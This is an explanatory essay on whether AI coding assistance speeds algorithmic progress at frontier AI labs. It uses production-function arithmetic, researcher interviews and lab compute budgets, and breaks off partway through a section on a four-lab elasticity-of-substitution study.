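# Whether faster coding speeds up algorithmic progress at frontier AI labs

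## From faster coding to better models: the steps and the arithmetic

An AI lab has two broad ways to make its next model better. It can train with more computing power (compute), or it can find training methods that produce a more capable model with the same compute. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, including data preparation, that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. It requires researchers and engineers to think up changes and code them, and chips to test whether they work.

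AI systems have taken over much of that code-writing at the frontier labs, the few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train the most capable models. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025. How much this speeds up the search for better methods is disputed. Faster coding should help a great deal if engineering labor is what limits the search, but much less if researchers mostly lack the compute to test their ideas at scale.

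### From an idea to a final run

Labs rarely describe their search in detail. One exception is *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), in which Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models, explains how it trained SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

The search starts with an idea, such as a different way for the model to relate words to one another or a new mixture of training data. Intuition is a poor guide to which ideas will work. For example, training on a large archive of scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training material. So someone writes the code for the change, and the team tests it with an ablation, a small training run in which only one thing changes. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens (word fragments),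 which took about a day and a half on eight H100s, Nvidia chips made for AI.

In Hugging Face's experience, a team can safely drop a change that hurts in a small test but needs to test a helpful one further, because gains at small scale sometimes vanish in larger models or longer runs. Hugging Face therefore ran larger tests on its full 3-billion-parameter model, using 100 billion tokens instead of the 11 trillion in the final training run (the run that produces the model a lab means to release or use). For bigger models, even tests of this kind take too much compute. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, ran some of their tests on a model with 3 billion.

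Changes that survive testing go into the final run. SmolLM3's final run used 384 chips for 30 days, or 276,480 chip-hours, and an unexpected problem forced the team to restart it after a trillion tokens. The restart, the debugging and more than 100 ablations used another 161,280 chip-hours, 58% of the main run's total. Testing can take a much larger share of the compute in post-training, which is everything done to a model after its initial training on text. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, part of a handbook on post-training, puts the compute for developing a recipe at up to 10 to 100 times that of the last few runs.

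Coming up with the idea, writing the code and interpreting the results all take labor, while the tests and the final run take compute. Researchers also have to wait for chips to become free or for a run to finish. A 37-hour test takes just as long if an AI system wrote its code instead of a person. But a faster coder can prepare more tests to run in parallel, if there are chips to run them on.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

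Researchers state the gain from a single innovation as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much training compute a run would need to match the same performance without it. With a 1.2x change, a run that uses 100 units of compute performs as well as a run that uses 120 units without the change. If changes do not interfere with one another, their gains multiply, so six 1.2x changes give almost 3x.

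Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses it to measure the gap between two models, as the factor by which a lab would have had to scale up compute to match the better model without any algorithmic innovation. Estimates of how fast the algorithmic part grows vary widely. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho guesses 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The rate is hard to estimate partly because some gains are scale-dependent, meaning their compute multiplier changes with the size of the training run.

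### The three links

Faster coding improves a lab's models in three steps. It raises labor uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply the useful work researchers and engineers do. Higher labor uplift speeds up algorithmic progress, which, together with growth in physical compute, raises the models' overall capability.

People often confuse these quantities. An engineer who codes three times as fast does not automatically get three times as much research done, and a lab whose researchers get twice as much done may improve its models only somewhat faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each step by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in an input. The elasticities of successive steps multiply, so several moderate ones give a small overall elasticity.

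Suppose a researcher spends half the working week coding, which is roughly the median answer Kwa gets when asking around, and AI makes coding five times faster. Ten hours of work used to include five hours of coding and five of other tasks, such as reading, thinking, planning and discussing ideas with colleagues. The coding now takes one hour, so the same work takes six hours, a labor uplift of 10/6, or about 1.67x. By Amdahl's law, even instantaneous coding would only raise the uplift to 2x, because the other five hours would remain.

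That figure holds only if the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. When coding is faster, researchers write more code, and some of it replaces thinking, because trying six variants can be quicker than reasoning about which one is best. In the version of the calculation that Kwa starts from, code and other work can partly replace each other, and the uplift would be the square root of 5, or 2.24x. But much of the extra code may have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. The 1.67x estimate is at the cautious end, but it is a reasonable starting point.

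For the step to algorithmic progress, take the pace of progress as proportional to

labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

where experiment compute is the part of a lab's development compute that goes to testing ideas. The exponents are an illustration, which Kwa borrows from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and not a measurement. With experiment compute held fixed, 1.67^0.55 makes algorithmic progress 1.32x faster.

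A lower exponent on labor is defensible. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab divides its budget to minimize costs, each input's exponent equals its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one third would cut 1.32x to 1.19x. If a lab cannot buy all the chips it wants, its spending understates how scarce compute is, which supports an even lower exponent on labor.

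How much faster algorithmic progress speeds up overall capability depends on how much of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms. Suppose half does, with physical training compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripling every year, so that effective compute grows 9x. If algorithmic progress now runs 1.32x faster, efficiency grows 4.3x a year instead of 3x, and effective compute grows 12.9x. On the logarithmic scale that matters for capability, overall progress is 1.16x faster.

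The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues use works out to about 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. With faster coding, a year that would have added 14.3 points adds 16.6.

On these assumptions, making coding five times faster speeds up overall progress by 16%. The more generous labor uplift of 2.24x raises this to 28%, while the cautious uplift with an exponent of one third lowers it to 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, such as optimizing code against an automatic test, from broad ones that matter across the economy. Better algorithms could improve the narrow ones much faster, and no exponent accounts for this difference.

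### Why the elasticity of substitution matters

The formula with 0.55 and 0.45 is a Cobb–Douglas function: output is each input raised to a fixed power and multiplied together. It builds in a particular view of how well labor can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general formula that leaves this open. With the same weights it reads

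Y = [0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, L is labor and E is experiment compute, each measured relative to a starting level of 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. Labor and compute are complements when σ is below 1, so the scarce one limits output, and substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas.

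The table holds experiment compute fixed and adds labor.

| σ | 1.67x the labor | 10x the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00x | 1.00x | 1.00x |
| 0.5 | 1.28x | 1.98x | 2.22x |
| 1 | 1.32x | 3.55x | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.35x | 4.79x | no ceiling |

At σ = 0, labor and compute work like left and right shoes, so extra labor is useless without more compute. At σ = 0.5, ten times the labor almost doubles output, and no amount of labor can raise it above 2.22x. The column for 1.67x seems easy to miss.

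For an uplift of that size, any σ between 0.5 and 2 gives nearly the same answer. The value of σ matters a great deal once AI multiplies research labor by ten or a hundred.

Published estimates do not settle the value. Whitfill and Wu's own fall on both sides of 1, depending on how they count compute.

### The two positions, and what would decide between them

People who expect most of a coding speedup to translate into faster algorithmic progress think that extra labor can get much more out of the same compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests running smaller and better-designed experiments, stopping failures early, and improving parts of the system that don't require large runs. More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. The essay puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor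 and compute, a little below 1, which would allow progress to become many times faster than today's before reaching any limit.

Those who expect faster coding to speed up algorithmic progress only a little think the research is compute-bound, meaning that more compute would speed it up much more than more labor would. They say that machine learning is empirical and that the tests that count are near-frontier experiments, which are runs large enough relative to the biggest current model to show whether an idea works at that scale. Ho, who leans toward this view, cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. As final training runs grow, each near-frontier experiment needs more compute.

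Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good point, but it is weaker if much of the measured progress came from applying a few scale-dependent innovations with ever more compute, as Epoch AI's essay suggests. In that case, steady progress does not show that researchers could do without large tests.

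*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that models as small as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip, follow regular scaling patterns. The patterns appeared only after an extensive search over training settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, no pattern was visible, and an accurate fit took 256. That favors the optimists, since AI coders can set up hundreds of small runs. But the largest model in the study had 268 million parameters, over 3,000 times fewer than Kimi K2, and the paper warns that small errors compound when extrapolating to larger models.

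More directly, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at the labs how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would help estimate the exponents but would do less to estimate σ, because with the weights above, twice the researchers yields 1.38x at σ = 0.5 and 1.51x at σ = 2, and few managers could guess that finely. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the cases better, but managers would have to imagine a lab they have never seen. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have labs randomize how much labor and compute each team gets, perhaps using AI labor in place of human labor to save money.

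Failing that, researchers can watch what happens as the tools improve. Clearly faster gains in algorithmic efficiency after a large rise in labor uplift would support the view that faster coding speeds up algorithmic progress, while an unchanged pace would suggest that compute is the limit. In either case, researchers would have to account for growth in compute. With an exponent of 0.45 on compute, a lab that triples its experiment compute in a year gets 1.64x the research output without any help from AI coders, more than the 1.32x from the fivefold coding speedup.

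## What researchers at the labs say limits them

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a lab with 900 times the labor, where 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy was as skilled as the original but thought 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips.

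Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One said research was already held up by a lack of compute, with a backlog of jobs to run. All five still expected progress to speed up. Forethought gives the range as 2 to 20 times faster, though the lowest individual answer is 1.5 times.

| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Normal progress, and how long it would take | Speedup of overall progress |
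|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x, rising to 3x |
| 2 | 2–10x | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 8–11x, possibly far more | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10x, falling to about 3x |
| 5 | no figure | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3x, rising to 5–10x |

The median guess is 3.3x if we take the shortest period each researcher gave. For 900 times the labor, the illustrative formula with labor^0.55 gives 42x, more than twice the highest guess.

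The gap has two possible explanations. If the formula's weights are right, labor and compute must be complements, and the median guess fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6. But σ = 1 with an exponent on labor of only 0.18 fits equally well, so a guess made for a scenario with 900 times the labor can't be used to choose between them. They imply different speedups at present. A fivefold coding speedup gives a labor uplift of 1.67x, which would make algorithmic progress 1.3x faster with σ = 0.6 and 1.1x faster with the low exponent.

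Compute may not explain the whole gap. One interviewee pointed out that adding engineers can slow a project because they all have to review each other's code, so some of the pessimism could be about the difficulty of organizing an enormous workforce.

### Why the guesses differ so much

Faster coding should help most with small experiments. The interviewees said that labs already run many of these and that the time it takes to write the code usually limits how many they can run. The value of the extra experiments depends on whether their results carry over to large models.

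Results from small models sometimes don't hold for larger ones. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on the older models might have dropped it. A lab can reduce this problem by looking for the smallest scale at which an effect shows up, and the AI copies might judge that scale better than people do. Researcher 3 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project 10 times faster, while Researcher 1 thought it would make that part 5% faster.

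The interviewees disagreed just as widely about bugs, with estimates from 5% to 5x, partly because they differed on what counts as a bug. One included experiments that run perfectly but answer a misguided question, and thought avoiding these would save a lot. Ordinary coding errors matter less for the most expensive runs because teams usually find them at a smaller scale first.

A skeptic argued that competent researchers already choose their experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another researcher thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so the copies could gain a lot by running more of the best ones.

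Constant monitoring would also let a lab stop failing runs early. Suppose half of all experiments fail, and an observer can spot each failure a quarter of the way through. Stopping them there would cut compute use by 37.5%, so the lab could run 1.6 times as many experiments with the same compute. But some changes only improve results late in a run, so the lab might stop those runs too soon.

I would not put much weight on any single figure, because the researchers' own numbers don't add up.

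Researcher 3's lowest estimates for the gains from fewer bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources multiply to 400x, but the same researcher's overall guess is 20x. Researcher 5's lowest estimates multiply to about 1.5x, but that researcher's overall guess is 3x. The products need not match the overall guesses exactly, because the gains overlap and most of them apply only to the experimental part of a project, but mismatches in both directions suggest that the estimates are rough impressions.

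Some of Researcher 5's missing speedup might come from work that needs little compute. Interviewees mentioned better prompts, the software that lets a model use tools, and fine-tuning. One of them thought fine-tuning was limited more by a shortage of talent than by a shortage of chips.

### The hours that coding takes

In a different set of interviews, for the Epoch AI report *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight AI researchers about how they spend their time. Only three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Coming up with hypotheses was vital but quick.

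One participant said that 60% of their time would be automated if an AI could implement and run well-defined experiments, such as swapping a less compute-intensive form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another) into an existing model. By Amdahl's law, that would make them 2.5 times as productive. Another expected to save only hours or days in a project of several months. This participant argued that in novel research, writing the code yourself teaches you which decisions went into it, which you need to know when something goes wrong. If so, researchers would lose some of the time saved by faster coding even if they had all the compute they needed.

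Two of the eight predicted that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain descriptions. Two others expected AI tools to have only a modest effect on research. Kwa estimates that AI was writing most of Anthropic's code about 16 months later, which supports the first two's prediction about coding. It doesn't refute the other two, because they doubted that agents able to do the example tasks would speed up research much.

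Three participants said that one obstacle was the compute needed to run the agents. A lab might prefer to use that compute for experiments or larger models.

In late 2024, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, began surveying frontier researchers about how much AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress across their whole company. Four estimated that progress was about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as it would have been with only the AI of 2022, and a fifth researcher estimated 2 times. The organizers suspected that even the lower estimates were too high, because at least two respondents seemed to confuse faster work with faster progress.

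The confusion matters because making progress 1.2x faster requires a labor uplift of 1.39x if the exponent on labor is 0.55, or 1.73x if it is one third. Both seem high for the coding assistants of late 2024. The survey is also nearly two years old, and METR's interviews with Anthropic staff are much more recent.

### Short of compute for what?

The best-known statement that compute limits research comes from Sholto Douglas, who was working on Google's Gemini models when he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024. He said his team was held back more by compute and research taste (skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing) than by engineering. He guessed that with ten times the compute, the Gemini program would go perhaps five times faster.

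His host called this an elasticity of 0.5, but in a Cobb–Douglas formula the exponent on compute would be log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. If doubling both inputs doubles the output, that leaves 0.30 for labor, close to the one third that salaries' share of spending suggests. The labor uplift of 1.67x would then multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by 1.17. Douglas was guessing on the spot, and he may have been counting larger training runs as well as experiments, which would make 0.70 too high for experiment compute alone.

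Even on these numbers, ten times the labor would double the pace of progress, so a researcher can truthfully say that compute is the bottleneck today and still benefit a lot from more labor. Asking people what they would give up is more informative than asking what limits them. OpenAI has since surveyed its staff about trading away compute or headcount.

Douglas also asked why Google couldn't put thousands more of its roughly 180,000 people to work on Gemini if engineering was so valuable. He called this a complex organizational problem. He said AI coders could be easier to bring up to speed than new colleagues, so they might avoid part of this problem. Google's difficulty in using more people is therefore only weak evidence that more AI labor would be wasted.

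On the same episode, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic objected that his field, interpretability, which studies what goes on inside models, was short of good engineers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* states that labs in general lack compute for experiments rather than researchers, citing a member of the Gemini team. Bricken's objection shows that this claim is too broad, but the claim could still hold for algorithmic progress, because interpretability does little to make training more efficient.

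A larger set of interviews is less one-sided than the podcast. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of frontier labs. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five, but one lab scientist called human time "a very key constraint on progress". The interviewers were asking what might hold up the automation of AI research, so participants who named compute were not necessarily describing what limits their own work. The sample is also far from random, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited accepted.

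Lab executives talk about compute constantly, and they often mean chips to serve customers. In February 2026, the head of Google AI Studio guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*. In June, OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested that the lab with the most compute would win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. Both were talking about demand from users.

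The two shortages are connected, because a chip that serves customers can't run experiments. Ten of the participants Field and colleagues interviewed brought up this trade-off. Brockman said in a December 2025 video that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to invest in research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes the video partly as a justification for OpenAI's huge spending on data centers, which is a good reason to discount his claim somewhat.

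### Fixed budgets and full queues

Management decides how much compute each team in a lab gets. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI set teams' compute budgets at quarterly meetings and let teams request extra "flex" compute in between. Management routinely turned down these requests from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. Members of a team like that will feel limited by compute whether or not the lab as a whole is, and writing code faster won't get them more compute before the next meeting.

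An anonymous commenter on the newsletter ChinaTalk goes further, arguing that if every team has a fixed budget and always queues enough experiments to use all of it, a new researcher speeds up progress only by having better ideas than the average colleague. The commenter doubts that AI researchers will have such ideas soon.

This argument is reasonable, but a full queue can keep the chips busy with experiments that aren't worth running. A team that can prepare ten experiments instead of two, and then run the most promising one, gets more from the same budget. But the team has to recognize the promising one in advance, and two participants in the 2025 interviews thought that telling good ideas from bad would be hard for AI.

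A lab can also change how much compute each team gets. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, a secondhand summary of a 2026 interview with Brockman, says that OpenAI moved compute from its video generator, Sora, to another line of models. If AI coders help one team get more out of each chip, management can give that team more chips. Other teams then have fewer, but the lab's total output can still rise.

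Management can also misallocate compute. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis, an outside analysis firm, wrote that it no longer considered Google DeepMind a frontier lab. It blamed poor compute allocation and departures from the lab's reinforcement learning teams. If the firm is right, DeepMind fell behind even though Google designs its own AI chips.

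## OpenAI's compute budget: experiments against final training runs

A lab's budget is in one respect better evidence than its researchers' guesses, because a lab that divides its budget badly wastes its own money. The best-documented budget is OpenAI's for 2024. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, meaning all the compute used to develop models rather than serve customers. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of the models it released.

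### How Epoch AI arrived at a tenth

The totals come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. They put training compute at $3 billion, inference (running finished models, mostly for customers) at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of what it spent on research compute that year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion, which brings R&D compute (training plus research) to $5 billion and the total to $6.8 billion. OpenAI owned very few chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all its compute.

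The doubling is a guess, but the conclusion barely depends on it. Final training runs would use 12% of R&D compute without the doubling, and 8% with a three-year schedule.

OpenAI doesn't publish what its final training runs cost, so Epoch AI estimated the cost of each one. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, because a model comes out some months after its training. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI thinks its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Each range goes from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the geometric midpoints give a cost of about $390 million.

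For the other models, Epoch AI divided the number of arithmetic operations in the run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly price of a chip. Even the high estimate for GPT-4o, 5 × 10^25 operations, implies a cost of only about $80 million if chips run at 35% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour. All the final runs together come to about $480 million.

That number could be far off. If the three inputs for GPT-4.5 vary independently, the 80% range for its cost is about $200 million to $750 million. But even with every input at its high end, the run would cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D compute spending.

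The spending totals are also somewhat uncertain because the investor documents' figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. Epoch AI points out that the totals are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and its reported large losses.

### What the other $4.5 billion bought

The $4.5 billion left after subtracting the final runs covers more than experiments. It also includes failed runs, models that OpenAI never released, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to train on), and any final run in late 2024 for a model that came out after March 2025. OpenAI labeled $3 billion as "training", six times the estimate for the final runs, but nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research.

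AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading lab will use 35% of its compute for research experiments and 20% for synthetic data. If OpenAI's $4.5 billion had split in the same proportion, experiments would have cost $2.9 billion, or 42% of all its compute, and the "most" in the headline claim would be wrong. This is only a rough check on how much the label matters, because the forecast is for a later and much more automated lab.

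Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applied much the same method to them. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

Companies behind the frontier can copy what works, so if experiments were mainly a search for new methods, MiniMax and Z.ai should have needed far fewer of them. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, though MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Hugging Face, which tested many published ideas for its small SmolLM3 model, put 63% of its compute into the main run. Plausibly, a known method still takes a lot of testing before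 it works in a lab's own large models, but there are too few cases to rely on this explanation.

Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, and that a dollar buys less computation in an experiment than in a final run, because chips sit idle between tests and jobs crash. If final runs take a tenth of the spending but use their chips twice as efficiently as experiments do, they account for 18% of the computation. Some of this waste is an engineering problem, so faster coding could let a lab run more experiments for the same money.

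OpenAI could have trained GPT-4.5 for longer and run fewer tests. It didn't, so its managers presumably thought the last dollar spent on development was worth at least as much as another dollar spent on the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes this choice to the cost of testing ideas at scale, which supports the view that research is limited by compute.

But the choice was between two uses of compute, so it is little evidence about labor. A lab short of good engineers could easily have the same budget, and the shortage could itself be why its experiments use so much compute. The lab might try hundreds of settings because nobody has had time to work out which ones matter, or repeat a large test because of a bug.

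The split shows how little a lab can gain by taking compute from its final runs. If OpenAI had released no models in 2024 and put the whole $480 million for final runs into development, it would have had 11% more for experiments and everything else in that category. Using the illustrative formula's exponent of 0.45 on experiment compute, algorithmic progress would have been 1.05x faster. Moving all the compute that served customers into development instead would have made progress 1.16x faster, but OpenAI would have had no revenue. A lab that wants many more experiments therefore has to buy more chips or get more out of the ones it has.

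### Budgets since 2024

OpenAI has mostly bought more chips. Its projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, so the share of R&D compute spent on final runs may well have fallen below a tenth.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. It is unclear how much of that is for R&D. Dwarkesh (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, guesses that at least half of OpenAI's compute now goes to inference, up from about a quarter in 2024. If inference takes exactly half, R&D would get $25 billion, five times as much as in 2024.

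Anthropic's figures are firmer because it has applied to list its shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on October 26 and amended it a week later. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. This fivefold rise, rather than faster coding, could explain any speedup in Anthropic's research over the same period. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's total compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

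The $5.93 billion combines experiments with final runs, so it can't be used to confirm or update the one-tenth figure. Anthropic also disclosed what it pays its staff, and the two numbers together allow an estimate of how important labor is.

### From cost shares to exponents

Suppose research output is labor^a × experiment compute^b, the Cobb–Douglas case, with a and b adding up to 1. Hiring 1% more labor raises output by a percent and costs 1% of the payroll. Buying 1% more compute raises output by b percent and costs 1% of the compute bill. If a dollar gets more output from one than from the other, the lab should move money toward it until the two are equal:

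a / payroll = b / compute bill

Since a and b sum to 1, a is payroll's share of the two costs combined. This is why Cunningham and colleagues' salary figure suggests an exponent of one third.

Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on about 5,300 staff in the first nine months of 2026, including $1.7 billion in the third quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). It therefore spent $3.1 billion in the first half. That figure covers salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Anthropic's research payroll is not public, but half of the total is a reasonable guess. If final runs take a tenth of the $5.93 billion, as at OpenAI, $5.3 billion is left for experiment compute.

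| What counts as labor | Labor cost | Compute cost | Exponent on labor | Algorithmic progress with 1.67x the labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the payroll | $1.5bn | $5.3bn | 0.22 | 1.12x |
| Half the payroll, plus Claude's work inside the company | $2.4bn | $4.4bn | 0.35 | 1.20x |
| The whole payroll | $3.1bn | $5.3bn | 0.37 | 1.21x |
| The whole payroll, plus deferred stock | $6.0bn | $5.3bn | 0.53 | 1.31x |

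The table includes a row with Claude because when Claude writes code for an Anthropic researcher, the cost appears in the compute bill but pays for labor. AI 2027 forecasts that 5–10% of a leading lab's compute will go to running AIs as researchers, and the table uses 10% of Anthropic's total.

Many employees receive deferred stock, which counts as an expense only once the company is listed. If Anthropic had completed its offering on June 30, it would have booked another $2.9 billion in expenses, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The last row overstates the cost of research labor because it counts everyone as a researcher and puts the whole $2.9 billion into one half-year, though staff earned some of it earlier.

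If a fivefold coding speedup gives a labor uplift of 1.67x, the cautious estimate, it would therefore speed up algorithmic progress by between 1.12x and 1.31x. Only the last row comes close to the 0.55 used in the illustrative formula. If the cost-share argument is right, a value nearer one third is probably better.

### When a lab can't buy the compute it wants

The argument assumes that a lab can buy as much of each input as it likes at the going price. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it could serve. It also buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its bill for early 2026 reflects forecasts it made in late 2024 or early 2025.

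A lab that runs short of compute has to pay more for it. Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of costlier short-term compute, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Dwarkesh calculates that Google is renting chips from SpaceX at about twice the spot price (the rate for capacity without long-term guarantees) because labs need large and secure clusters.

Suppose an extra chip-hour is worth twice what Anthropic pays on average. The lab would then behave as if its experiments cost $10.7 billion instead of $5.3 billion. If half the payroll counts as labor, this change lowers the exponent on labor from 0.22 to 0.13, and the same coding speedup makes algorithmic progress only 1.07x faster.

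Researchers may be just as hard to get as compute. The enormous pay offers to a few stars suggest that labs can't hire as many excellent people as they want, in which case payroll understates the value of labor too. Doubling both costs would bring the exponent back to 0.22. Compute seems scarcer than researchers at Anthropic, but there is no good estimate of what an extra researcher is worth to the company.

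### When σ is not 1

For a small change in labor, labor's cost share gives the right estimate of the effect on output whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ, as long as the lab minimizes its costs and doubling both inputs doubles output. For a large change, the estimate can be badly wrong because the exponent on labor also changes.

If labor makes up 30% of a lab's cost, σ hardly matters for an uplift of 1.67x, as with the illustrative weights. It matters more with ten times the labor, which raises output 1.4x at σ = 0.5, 2.0x at σ = 1 and 2.7x at σ = 2. At that point, another 1% of labor adds 0.04% to output if σ is 0.5, but 0.58% if σ is 2.

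All three versions of the lab have the same budget today, so a single year's accounts are not enough to distinguish them. Estimating σ requires data on how labs changed their mix of staff and compute as the relative prices of the two changed.

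## A study of four labs: can research labor replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four labs changed their mix of staff and compute as compute became cheaper. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023. When they measured research compute in ordinary units of computation, they found a σ of 2.58, which would make it easy for labor to replace compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, they found −0.10, which is so close to zero that extra labor would be nearly useless without more experiments.

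### How the estimate works

Computation has become far cheaper over the past decade, while researchers' pay has not. A lab that can easily replace labor with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. A lab that needs the two in fixed proportions should leave the ratio alone. If each lab minimizes the cost of its research, this becomes an equation:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

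Each lab has its own constant, which accounts for lasting differences between labs. If labor became ten times as expensive relative to compute, a lab with σ = 1 would use ten times as much compute per employee, and a lab with σ = 2.58 would use 380 times as much.

The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from salespeople. The best wage data are in DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu estimated pay for the other years and labs from job postings, news reports and salary websites. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the rental rate of the chips each lab was probably using by the amount of computation those chips perform.

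Research compute is the least reliable of the four series, because labs don't publish it. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of the models each lab released in a year and took a third of the total, since OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. This approximation is very rough. OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million that year, a third of which is $160 million, but Epoch AI's figures leave about $4.5 billion for experiments and other development compute. Each lab's constant would absorb an error of the same proportion every year, but the estimate goes wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

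### Raw compute or near-frontier experiments

The equation above treats every unit of computation alike. But testing an idea near the scale of the largest current model takes far more computation than it did in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried counting the near-frontier experiments a lab could afford:

experiments = x × research compute / training compute

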